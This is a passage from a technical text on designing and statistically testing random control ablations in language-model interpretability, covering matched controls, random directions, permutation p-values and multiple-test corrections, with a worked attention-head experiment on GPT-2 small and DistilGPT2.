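The simplest control matches only the amount removed. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reports such a control for damage to the key matrices of Gemma-3-1B, which attention heads use to choose the tokens they attend to. Damaging these matrices in the first 13 layers shortened the model's answers to about a tenth of their normal length. Damaging the same number of random weights, about 3.8 million, left the length unchanged, so the number of weights damaged cannot explain the effect. The comparison doesn't show what damaging another complete set of matrices would do.

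Other controls also match the type of component. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) studies a small set of neurons whose removal makes a model fail at nearly everything. Removing random neurons from the same kinds of weight matrix did only limited damage. A further control removed the neurons with the largest weights, to test whether large weights alone explained the failure. This did more harm than random removal but did not cause complete collapse.

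Matching only the number of components can give a very misleading baseline. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has six layers with ordinary attention and 18 with linear attention, a substitute that takes less compute. They compared skipping all layers of one type with skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 7.6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.6 equally likely tokens.

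| Layers skipped | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6 |
| All 6 attention layers | 625 |
| 6 random layers, mean of 5 draws | 41,154 |
| All 18 linear-attention layers | 268,337 |
| 18 random layers, mean of 5 draws | 1,748,920 |

Random removal appears 66 times as harmful as removing the attention layers only because one of the five random draws, which included layer 0, gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, less than the 625 for the attention layers. Averaging the losses before converting to perplexity would have given at most about 1,250 for the random draws. Layer 0 uses linear attention, so it is never removed with the attention layers, but a random draw of six layers includes it a quarter of the time. If the random draws had always kept layer 0, the attention layers would have appeared to matter slightly more than others.

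Layer 0 cannot explain the result for 18 layers, because the targeted removal always includes it. However, both perplexities in that comparison are so high that the model has practically stopped predicting text. Accuracy was no more informative, averaging 0.210 over five benchmarks without the attention layers and 0.206 without six random layers. Many individual scores were near chance or zero. Borobia and colleagues urge caution about the six-layer comparison because of its high variance.

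For smaller components, the usual solution is a layer-matched control. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used one in *Thought Anchors* to test "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences in a model's written reasoning. They studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with 1,920 heads, in which receiver heads are more common in late layers. So for every layer in which they removed $k$ receiver heads, they removed $k$ random other heads from the same layer in a separate run. They tested accuracy on 32 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each.

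| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered it by 26.8 points, nearly three quarters as much. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.02$), but without the control, a reader might have attributed the whole fall to the receiver heads.

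In some late layers, more than half of the heads were targets, so too few others remained for a random control of equal size. There, Bogdan and colleagues instead removed the heads that concentrate least. In a layer where 60% of the heads are targets, the control removes the 60% that concentrate least, so 20% of the layer's heads are in both groups. This overlap probably makes the measured difference between the groups smaller. The control is also no longer random in those layers.

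### Latents that are silent on the test text

Unlike layers and heads, most SAE latents are inactive on most tokens. Zero-ablating an inactive latent changes nothing, so the KL divergence is exactly zero. A control drawn at random from the whole dictionary may therefore consist mainly of ablations that remove nothing.

Suppose 90% of random latents are inactive on the test prompts, and knocking out one of the rest produces an average KL divergence of 0.02. The average across all the random latents is then 0.002. A target latent with a KL divergence of 0.02 looks ten times as important as a random latent, although its effect is the same as that of an average active one.

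*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reduces this problem by drawing random latents only from those whose activation differed between two versions of a prompt in at least one training example. Such a latent can still be inactive on most test prompts. A closer match also requires similar activation frequencies, which vary widely. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and takes its frequencies for a public set of SAEs from the website Neuronpedia. Published frequencies may not hold for a narrow set of prompts, so it is safer to count activations on those prompts directly.

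The count has to include every ablated position, since many of the latents Guo and colleagues studied were inactive at the last position but active earlier in the prompt. Mean ablation changes even inactive latents, because it sets them to their average values. Random latents then have some effect, but it comes from adding a small amount of an absent feature rather than removing one that was present.

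### Activation norm, weight norm and the length of the edit

Two latents, or two neurons, can be active equally often but to very different degrees. Zeroing a neuron with activation $a$ and output column $w$ removes a vector of length $|a|\,\lVert w \rVert$ from the stream. If two neurons both have an activation of 2 but their columns have lengths 1 and 3, the removed vectors have lengths 2 and 6. Matching controls on activation alone would miss this difference.

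In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) took one layer of Gemma 4 31B, kept its weights fixed, and trained a small agent around it to move cubes in a simulated robotics task. The layer has 32 attention heads. On English text, head 28 strongly attends to earlier tokens that match the current one. Zeroing this head lowered the agent's success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%.

| Control heads, all from the same layer | Average fall in success | Effect of head 28 relative to control |
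|---|---|---|
| One head with little text matching | 16.7 points | 3.2 times |
| Three heads closest in activation norm | 18.9 points | 2.8 times |
| Three heads closest in output-projection norm | 45.6 points | 1.2 times |

The output-projection norm measures the size of the weights that turn a head's output into an addition to the residual stream. Head 28 hardly stands out from heads with similarly large output weights. Zeroing each head in turn supports this, since three other heads caused larger falls than head 28, and two of them are in the control matched on output weights.

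However, the evidence that output weights explain the effect is weak. Each success rate comes from 30 attempts, so one success changes it by 3.3 percentage points, and each matched control contains only three heads. In a regression over all 32 heads that included three other properties, output-projection norm did not predict the damage ($p = 0.75$). The three matched heads may include two that matter for other reasons. The ratio of 3.2 is also unstable. When Bektursun trained the agent five times from different starting points, it averaged 1.82 and ranged from 1.17 to 3.20.

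Researchers can avoid choosing between activations and weights by matching the length of the vector that the ablation actually removes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this for groups of latents. Its procedure adds random latents to a control group $R$ one by one until

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{j \in R} z_j d_j \Big\rVert \approx \Big\lVert \sum_{j \in T} z_j d_j \Big\rVert,$$

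where $T$ is the target group and $z_j d_j$ is the contribution of latent $j$. The groups may then contain different numbers of latents. Silent latents add nothing to the sum, so they can't fill up the control.

*DV-Lens* (2026) compares weight-matrix columns linked to a concept with random columns of nearly the same norm, discarding pairs whose norms differ by more than 2.5%. Edits to the concept-linked columns succeeded in 30.8% of cases, and edits to the random ones in 3.1%. The comparison uses one random draw per setting, so it doesn't measure how much the 3.1% would vary between draws.

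*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) matches the shift in activation instead. It moves neurons associated with one language from their average activation on that language to their average on other languages. The control moves random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the control did about 1% as much damage to the target language as moving the language neurons did, and it harmed that language no more than others. But matching standard deviations ignores the neurons' output columns, so the two sets of neurons may still have made changes of different lengths to the residual stream.

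### Why a random direction is a weak control

Researchers have to generate the control for a direction because there is no list of similar components to draw from. They usually draw every coordinate from a normal distribution and rescale the resulting vector to length 1. This makes all directions equally likely, a property called isotropy.

In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compared random directions with one that controls whether a model declines to answer. It reports cosines of about $0 \pm 0.02$ in Qwen3-4B, where $d$ is 2,560, as the formula predicts. Pushing activations along a random direction did not systematically change how often the model declined.

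A random direction should have almost no overlap with the target direction, but it also overlaps very little with the activations. This matters most when the ablation projects a direction out. The average squared projection of an activation $h$ onto a random direction is $\lVert h \rVert^2 / d$. For an activation of length 100 in 2,560 dimensions, the typical projection is about 2. If the projection onto the target direction is 20, the edit from removing the random direction is only a tenth as long, so the control is not matched in size.

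Giving the random vector the target's length fixes this, but activations may still vary much less along the random direction than along the target. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 dimensions account for 90% of the variance. A direction chosen uniformly at random has on average only 1% of its squared length in those 10 dimensions. Most of the edit goes into dimensions where activations vary little, and which may have little effect on later layers. A target direction found in real activations is likely to have much more of its length in the 10 dimensions, and may have a larger effect for that reason alone.

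In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), pushing a Qwen model's activations along a "language" direction made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese in response to English prompts, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of equal length. General disturbance is unlikely to cause an effect as specific as fluent switching into one language. But random directions can have effects too. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the frequency of one category of story event by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. The target direction had much larger effects, but another random direction might have raised the frequency, so testing only one gives a poor estimate of what random directions do.

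### Random directions that resemble real activations

A 2024 study of GPT-2 small showed how much the choice of random direction can change a result. Earlier experiments had found that pushing activations along SAE directions changed the model's predictions more than pushing along isotropic ones. Some researchers took this as a sign that SAEs find directions the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with random directions that vary in the same way as real activations. They drew two artificial activations $x_1$ and $x_2$ from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations and used the difference:

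$$d = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert}.$$

In the example with 1,000 dimensions, such a difference would have about 90% of its squared length in the 10 dimensions that vary most.

An earlier version of this baseline used $x_1 - x$, where $x$ is the activation being edited. Moving in that direction partly erases $x$, which changed the output more than moving along $x_1 - x_2$. Differences between two real activations gave nearly the same results as differences between two artificial ones, so the larger effect came mostly from the $-x$ term.

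With the new baseline, the SAE directions lost much of their apparent advantage. They all still had a larger effect on KL divergence than isotropic directions, but some had a larger effect than covariance-based directions and others a smaller one, depending on the type of SAE and how many latents it uses per token. Directions from sparser SAEs had larger effects. Researchers had also called SAE reconstruction errors pathological, because replacing an activation with its reconstruction seemed to do far more damage than an isotropic change of equal length. At layer 6, the damage was about the same as for covariance-based directions, although the match was less close at some other layers.

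These experiments added directions of latents that were inactive in the text, whereas a knockout removes something that is present. Lee and Heimersheim mention an earlier finding that ablating a feature changes the output much more than doubling it, although the two edits have the same length and point in opposite directions. Even a random vector with the right length and covariance may therefore be too weak a control for a knockout.

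Covariance matching isn't always the stricter choice. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions in which part of the network keeps random directions. It tested both isotropic and covariance-based directions and used whichever performed better. Covariance-based directions performed better for one kind of partly random SAE, and isotropic directions did for two others. Trained SAEs were significantly better at editing the model's behaviour in only 20 of 30 comparisons.

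A control can also copy the procedure that produced the target direction. Many directions are averages of the differences $d_i$ between activations on paired prompts, such as one in which the model declines and one in which it answers. *SteerCheck* (2026) multiplies each difference by a random sign $\epsilon_i = \pm 1$ before averaging:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i d_i.$$

The prompts and the averaging stay the same, but the labels no longer have a consistent meaning. If the resulting directions work as well as the target, the labels contributed nothing to the target's effect.

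A failed direction from another model is a less informative control. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, projected out a direction linked to giving up a correct answer when a user objects. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct answers that the model replaced with wrong ones fell by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). Their control was a direction built the same way in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, where it had failed their validation test. Removing it reduced the share by 2.1 points, with an interval from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 2.1. The intervals overlap widely, and an experiment on the smaller model can't show what removing some other direction from the larger one would do.

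### Matching the disturbance instead of the length

Edits of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so some researchers match the disturbance instead. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed in their computation. A model might answer yes because it detects the particular edit, or because any disturbance affects its answers. To separate the two, Ferrara planned a control that adds a random direction, with its strength adjusted to shift the next-token distribution as much as the target edit does. According to Ferrara, random directions of equal length do less damage, so matching only the length makes the target look more distinctive than it is.

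The adjustment worked well in Qwen2.5-7B, where the target edit caused an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.234 and the random edit 0.231. In Mistral-7B, the values were 0.057 and 0.080, so the random edit was about 40% too strong. The other six models had only random directions of length 1. A study that describes its control as matched on impact should therefore report the impact that control had. Here, the differences between the controls didn't affect the main conclusion, because no model could reliably distinguish an edit from no edit.

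Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, measured how much results differ between matching by length and matching by KL divergence. An activation can often be written as a sum of SAE directions in more than one way, and they compared edits based on two such sums rather than on random components. In Llama-3.1-8B, they selected 12 latents that influence whether the model continues a sentence with "is" or "are", and transferred the activations of these latents from a singular sentence to a plural one, or the reverse. One version of this edit used the activations from the SAE's encoder, and the other used activations refitted by least squares.

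They then rescaled the refitted edit to match the strength of the encoder's edit and compared how each edit changed the difference between the two logits. The encoder's edit made the model prefer the other sentence's verb on 175 of 304 new inputs.

| Result on 304 inputs | Equal length | Equal KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Average remaining difference in effect | 0.181 logits | 0.021 logits |
| Switches lost after rescaling | 11 of 175 | 0 of 175 |
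| New switches after rescaling | 1 | 0 |

On 12 inputs, whether the two edits seemed to agree depended on how they were matched. The matching methods ranked differently on 24 inputs about choosing between "himself" and "herself". The remaining difference was 0.085 logits when the edits had equal total length, 0.047 when they had equal KL divergence, and only 0.012 when they had equal length at each token. The two edits pointed in nearly the same direction but distributed their length differently over the tokens, which a single scaling factor could not correct.

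Edits of equal length can still differ in their effects. In a test on Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues constructed edits that had the same length as the encoder's edit at every token but overlapped less with it. On the 478 of 504 inputs where KL matching later succeeded, the effects of the two edits differed by an average of 0.752 logits. After KL matching, the average difference was 0.028 logits.

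### When matching removes the effect under test

KL matching can force two effects to agree, so the fall from 0.752 to 0.028 is not enough to show that it is the better control. Suppose a model gives "is" and "are" a probability of 0.5 each and no other word is possible. An edit that changes these to 0.6 and 0.4 has a KL divergence of about 0.02. Any other edit with the same KL divergence must also change both probabilities by 0.1, in one direction or the other. Matching therefore makes the shifts equal in size, whatever the edits do inside the model.

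In the most extreme form of overmatching, a researcher scales every random control until its KL divergence on the test prompts equals the target's, then compares those same KL divergences, so the ratio of target to control is 1 for every target. Zhang and colleagues note that their method uses the outputs being evaluated, and therefore treat it as a way to find remaining disagreement. The method doesn't show which edit better reflects how the model works.

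They also tried leaving the two answer words out of the KL divergence. On the 304 Llama inputs, this gave an average difference of 0.029 logits and lost two switches. On 40 inputs with "himself" and "herself", the difference was larger than with no rescaling. Leaving out the answer words therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem, and the probabilities of related words may still contain information about the answer.

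Matching one quantity and comparing another is more dependable. Ferrara matched the shift in the next-token distribution and compared the models' reports. For a neuron labelled "city names", one could match the overall KL divergence and compare the signed change in the probability of the country.

Random directions can also be matched on prompts other than those used in the comparison. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests directions meant to change particular behaviours, and scales random directions until they disturb the output on unrelated prompts as much as the target directions do. The matching succeeded in 94.7% of attempts. The target directions shifted the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, while the matched random directions produced a shift near zero, as did controls matched on length or built from shuffled labels.

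This method works for a direction that researchers add to every prompt, but it is less suitable for removing a latent that is active only on city names. Removing that latent changes nothing on unrelated prompts, so the matched control would also have to do almost nothing and would be another empty control.

Overmatching can happen even when the matching doesn't use the output. A head with large output weights may be important because it writes strongly to the stream, and matching on output weights then removes part of the reason the model depends on it. The ratio of 1.2 for head 28 of Gemma 4 means that the head matters little more than others with similarly large output weights. The agent still depends on the head, since its success rate fell to 10% when the head was knocked out. Whether the ratio counts against a claim depends on whether the claim is about the head's importance or about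 something special in what it computes.

Controls built from the target's own data can contain part of the target. *SteerCheck*'s random-sign method gives each pair's difference a random sign, but the positive and negative signs rarely balance exactly, so part of the shared difference remains in the control. If the shared part of the differences is as long as the part that varies between pairs, an imbalance of one standard deviation gives the control a cosine of about 0.71 with the target. Using more pairs doesn't help, because both parts shrink at the same rate in the control. *SteerCheck* therefore measures how much each control resembles the target.

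Failed matches need to be reported too, because excluding them can leave only the easier cases. Zhang and colleagues limited how far they could scale an edit, and matched only 16 of 40 constructed edits on the "himself" and "herself" task. When they raised the limit for all their tasks, the newly matched inputs generally showed larger differences than those matched before.

Random components can rarely be matched to the target on every property, since a layer with 32 heads has few that are similar in every respect. Several controls, each designed to test a different explanation, are usually more informative than a single control matched on as many properties as possible.

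| Rival explanation for a large effect | What to match | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing this many components would do similar damage anywhere | Number | One critical layer can dominate the average |
| Any component of this kind matters as much | Type | No control remains if the target includes every component of the type |
| The target lies in a sensitive layer | Layer | The layer may contain too few other components |
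| The random latents were inactive | Activation frequency on the test prompts | Active latents can still differ in strength |
| The target is more strongly active | Activation norm | Output weights can differ |
| The target has larger output weights | Output-weight norm | Large weights may be part of why the target matters |
| Any edit of this length has such an effect | Length of the edit | Random directions may lie where activations hardly vary |
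| Any edit along common directions of variation has such an effect | Covariance of activations | Adding a typical vector differs from removing one that is present |
| The same procedure would find such a direction with any labels | Prompts and procedure, with shuffled labels | The new direction may still resemble the target |
| Any equally strong disturbance has such an effect | KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence | Matching on the outcome can erase the difference under test |

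## How to compare the target with many random draws: an experiment on GPT-2 small

Removing different random components has somewhat different effects, even when they all match the target well. Researchers therefore repeat the random removal many times and see where the target's effect falls among the results.

### The target's rank among its controls

Suppose a researcher draws $B$ random controls, and $k$ of them have an effect at least as large as the target's. The p-value is

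$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

If the target were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top $k+1$ would be $p = (k+1)/(B+1)$. For example, if 3 of 99 controls have an effect at least as large as the target's, $p = 0.04$. A small p-value means that components drawn from the same pool rarely have an effect as large as the target's. It is not the probability that the model makes no use of the target.

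*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using the plain share $k/B$ leads to too many false findings. With 20 draws and a cutoff of 0.05, a target passes if $k = 0$ or $k = 1$. If the target is no different from its controls, all 21 possible values of $k$ are equally likely, so it would pass about 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. The share can also be exactly zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

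The number of draws limits how small the p-value can get, even when no control comes close to the target.

| Random draws | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 250 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

The number of available controls can also limit how small the p-value gets. In a layer with 32 heads, a single target head has only 31 layer-matched controls, so its p-value cannot fall below 1/32, or about 0.031. Sets of heads allow many more controls, since there are about 481 million ways to choose five heads out of 144.

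### Variation across draws and variation across examples

An effect measured on 400 prompts is uncertain because 400 other prompts would have given a different average. The effect of random controls is also uncertain because it depends on which components were drawn. Adding prompts reduces only the first uncertainty, and adding draws reduces only the second.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, separated the two. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which takes images as well as text. They scored how much each head attends to the relevant part of the image, using 12 variants of the score, and selected the top 100 heads under each variant. They then ran two tests on each set. In the steering test, they forced the heads to attend to one part of the image and measured how much this moved the answer towards what was shown there. In the masking test,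 they stopped the heads from attending to the image at all and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell, minus the fall on an unrelated image. The results for one of the 12 sets were as follows.

| Test | Selected heads (95% interval over 400 questions) | Random heads from the same layers, mean (95% interval over 20 draws) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.148 (0.114 to 0.183) | 0.147 (0.024 to 0.271) | 0.43 |
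| Masking | 0.126 (0.086 to 0.165) | −0.001 (−0.002 to −0.001) | 0.004 |

The p-value for masking comes from 250 draws. For steering, the interval over questions lies well above zero, so steering these heads moves the answer. But steering random heads moved it just as much on average, which the interval over questions could not have shown.

The interval for the random heads can also be misleading, because it describes their mean. It shrinks as the number of draws grows, even if the individual sets differ as much as before, so the target's effect should be reported alongside the spread of individual controls. The interval's width, with 20 draws, implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 between sets. Across all 12 settings, single layer-matched sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. If Kadir and Sonntag had used only one of these sets as a control, they could have found the selected heads to be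 much better than random heads, or much worse. They point out that two earlier studies of such heads each relied on a single random draw.

Resampling random seeds and test questions together can also capture both sources of variation in one interval. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) does this when comparing two rules for choosing which heads to delete from reasoning models. In one model with 7 billion parameters, the accuracy difference between the rules was −7.2, +22.8 and −18.8 percentage points for three random samples of the data the rules relied on. Each figure came from more than 500 test problems, but the 95% interval still ran from −18.6 to +21.2, and Mishra calls the result unresolved. The random draws were of data rather than components, but as with components, testing on more problems would have helped little.

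### A single random draw on Pythia 1B

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) gives an example of how far one random control can be from typical. In the task, a sequence of random tokens contains a token A followed by B and ends with A again, so the model should predict B next. Pythia 1B, which has 1 billion parameters, did so in 4.05% of 2,000 sequences.

Xu selected 11 heads that attend from the final A to the earlier B at least ten times as strongly as to an average position. Zeroing them lowered accuracy to 0%. Zeroing 11 other heads, drawn at random from the same layers, raised it to 36.05%, which, taken alone, would suggest that removing random heads makes the model nine times as good at the task. Xu then drew eight more random sets, and did the same for two other models.

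| Model | Intact accuracy | First random set | Mean of eight further sets | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

The first Pythia set had the highest accuracy of all nine. Xu looked for the heads responsible, but removing only the suspected heads did not reproduce the increase, and leaving them out of the random set did not eliminate it.

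Xu considers one draw enough if the control has little effect, and recommends at least five if the effect is large or has an unexpected sign. The Pythia data are a reason to doubt the first part of this advice. One further set gave 28.30%, but the other seven average about 5.1%, close to the intact model. With a single draw, Xu would probably have seen little effect and had no reason to suspect that other sets could raise accuracy so much. In OLMo 1B the first draw was typical, but Xu needed the additional draws to know this.

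The selected heads still stand out, since all nine random sets left Pythia 1B's accuracy above 0%. But nine draws cannot give a p-value below 0.1, and an accuracy that starts at 4.05% can fall by only 4.05 percentage points.

### Why the top of a ranking needs new data

The rank test assumes that the researcher chose the target without looking at the effects used in the test. Suppose a model has 144 heads that do nothing for a task, and each head's measured effect has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The highest of the 144 measurements will typically be around 0.13 nats. If the researcher picks that head as the target and compares it with the others on the same prompts, no other head can exceed it, so the p-value will be as small as possible even though the head's expected effect on new prompts is zero.

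The solution is to rank components on one part of the data and test the selected ones on held-out data. How well the ranking carries over depends on the kind of component. Mishra ranked MLP neurons in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters by how much damage mean-ablating them caused, separately on each half of the data. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.059 for single neurons, 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100. Picking the top neuron from one half would have been little better than picking at random. The median effect of a neuron was 0.000024 nats, smaller than the 0.0001 nats from a disturbance the size of a rounding error. These figures describe ordinary neurons and averages over many tokens, so they do not rule out exceptional neurons with large effects on particular words.

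Researchers also choose the layer, the replacement value and the measure, often after seeing some results. Setting aside a third part of the data guards against this. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses 202 multiple-choice questions to develop its method, 298 to check once that the method runs properly, and 1,616 for the final test, which also runs only once. A fixed calculation on each question's identifier assigns it to one of the three parts, so nobody can move a question that gives an unwanted result.

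### Testing many components

Testing many components can produce false positives even on held-out data. If a researcher tests 100 components that do nothing, about five will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. The standard analysis they used tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

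The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests $m$. For random controls, it also increases the number of draws. The smallest possible p-value must reach $0.05/m$, so

$$\frac{1}{B+1} \le \frac{0.05}{m}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad B \ge 20m - 1.$$

Twelve tests require at least 239 draws each, and 144 tests require 2,879. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads. With 20 draws, no set could have passed, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.048 and $12 \times 0.048$ is about 0.57. They drew 250 controls for two of the sets, and both sets did better than all 250 in the masking test, which gave a corrected p-value of 0.048. They used Holm's method, which treats the smallest p-value as Bonferroni's does and is more lenient with the rest. Other sets also did better than all 20 of their controls, so the fact that only two passed the correction depends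 partly on how many draws each set received.

Small errors in p-values become serious when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws for each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will have a share $k/B$ of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests can change a zero. With 1,000 draws per neuron, the same would happen to about 14 of the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, even if none had any effect.

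Comparing every component with all the others also fails, because even the highest of $m$ components has a p-value of $1/m$, which becomes 1 after correcting for $m$ tests. A practical alternative is to select a few components on one half of the data and test them as one set on the other half, which counts as a single test.

If researchers do report the best of many components, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* recommends giving both the plain estimates and the corrected intervals to show how much the selection matters. It also mentions methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those accepted. These methods are usually less strict than Bonferroni's correction and suit a search for candidates better than a claim about one component.

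### Ratios to a control near zero

Researchers sometimes summarise a comparison as a ratio. Suppose removing the target lowers a logit by 11.06, and removing random components lowers it by 0.05 on average. The target's effect is then "221 times random". If another batch of random components averaged 0.10, the ratio would be 111, and if it averaged 0.01, the ratio would be 1,106. The ratio changes even though the target's effect stays the same, because the random average in the denominator is small and its error is large relative to its size.

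The ratio is meaningless if the control average is negative. In Kadir and Sonntag's masking test, the selected heads scored 0.126 and the random heads −0.001, so the ratio would be −126.

The difference between target and control is much more stable. In the example it is 11.01, and with the other two batches it would be 10.96 and 11.05. A useful report gives the target's effect with its interval over examples, the mean and spread of the controls in the same units, the number of draws and the p-value. Some studies also divide the difference by the controls' standard deviation. Kadir and Sonntag's two best sets were 17 to 19 standard deviations above their controls in the masking test. This standardized difference keeps a meaningful sign, but it also becomes very large when the controls barely vary, so it cannot replace the effect itself.

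### The experiment on GPT-2 small: hook and measure

Huang applied most of these safeguards to the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small to find out when zeroing heads supports a causal claim, using copying as the example. Each prompt consisted of four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the correct next word was the fourth. Before measuring any effects, Huang divided 200 prompts into a discovery half and a held-out half. Huang used a second task, 200 additions such as "7+5", only to check whether the effect of the selected heads was specific to copying.

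For each head, Huang measured how much removing it lowered the log-probability of the correct answer. The effects measured with the faulty hook, which cuts after the output projection, were almost unrelated to those measured with the correct one (correlation 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Anyone using the faulty hook would have chosen five heads to study without having removed any head. After this check, no claim about a particular head could rest on results from the faulty hook, including claims that a head does not matter.

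Huang then compared two measures, accuracy and log-probability, on the intact model. Accuracy was 99.5% on copying and 0.0% on addition. Because addition accuracy could not fall further, any loss of copying accuracy would have looked specific to copying, even if the knockout had also damaged addition. Huang therefore selected and tested the heads by log-probability, which averaged −0.83 on copying (a probability of about 0.44) and −7.44 on addition.

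### The five selected heads against 1,000 draws

On the discovery half, the heads with the largest effects were heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on the held-out half (rank correlation 0.974). The differences between heads therefore recurred on new prompts, unlike the differences between Mishra's single neurons.

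On the held-out prompts, removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474), which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 layer-matched sets. The random sets averaged a drop of 0.029 nats (middle 90% from −0.033 to 0.113), and the layer-matched sets averaged 0.051 (middle 90% from 0.001 to 0.098). No set reached 0.412, so both p-values were 0.001. The results support the claim that removing these heads harms copying more than removing other heads, even heads from the same layers, and that the difference holds on new prompts.

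Huang removed each of the 144 heads separately, recorded the effect, and scored each set of five by the average effect of its heads. The 2,000 control sets therefore needed no more runs of the model, and the whole experiment took about 200 seconds on a computer without a graphics processor. The averages do not show how the model would perform with all five heads missing at once, so the claim is limited to heads removed one at a time.

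The small p-values were also almost certain in advance. Because the ranking was so stable, the top five heads from the discovery half were bound to rank near the top in the held-out half too, and a set of lower-ranked heads cannot have a higher average. The p-values are mainly evidence that the ranking holds on new prompts. The gap between 0.412 and 0.051 is a better measure of how unusual the five heads are.

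### Whether the effect is specific to copying

Huang next subtracted the five heads' effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so removing one of these heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27 nats on average. For random sets, the difference averaged 0.011 nats, with the middle 90% between −0.130 and 0.163. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 had a difference at least as large as the five heads' (p = 0.078).

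Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, having decided beforehand to report the result whatever it was. The heads still had a larger effect on copying than either kind of control, with p-values of 0.001. But the difference between copying and addition shrank to 0.056 nats, and its p-value rose to 0.274, so Huang could not claim that the five heads serve copying in particular. Huang did not try other comparison tasks. With enough of them, one would probably have given a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

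The same procedure gave a different answer on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads.

| Result | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between faulty and correct hook | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy on copying | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy on addition | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Held-out effect of the selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Held-out effect of random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
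| Held-out effect of layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Effect on copying minus effect on addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| p-value of that difference | 0.078, then 0.274 | 0.001 |

In DistilGPT2, removing the selected heads harmed copying much more than it harmed addition, which is evidence that the effect is specific to copying, at least compared with addition. Ratios can also mislead when comparing the two models. The selected heads had about 14 times the effect of random heads in GPT-2 small and only 7 times in DistilGPT2, but both the effect and its difference from the random average were larger in DistilGPT2.

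Huang does not claim to know what the heads compute in either model. The experiment used only zero ablation, and Huang says the result still needs to be checked with mean ablation.

### Random circuits as a reference

Random heads are suitable controls for a claim about heads. To test whole circuits, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built random circuits. They examined four circuits that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 small and smaller transformers. To make a random circuit, they added random paths from the model's input to its output until it had as many connections as the circuit they were testing. They then knocked out the tested circuit and 100 random ones.

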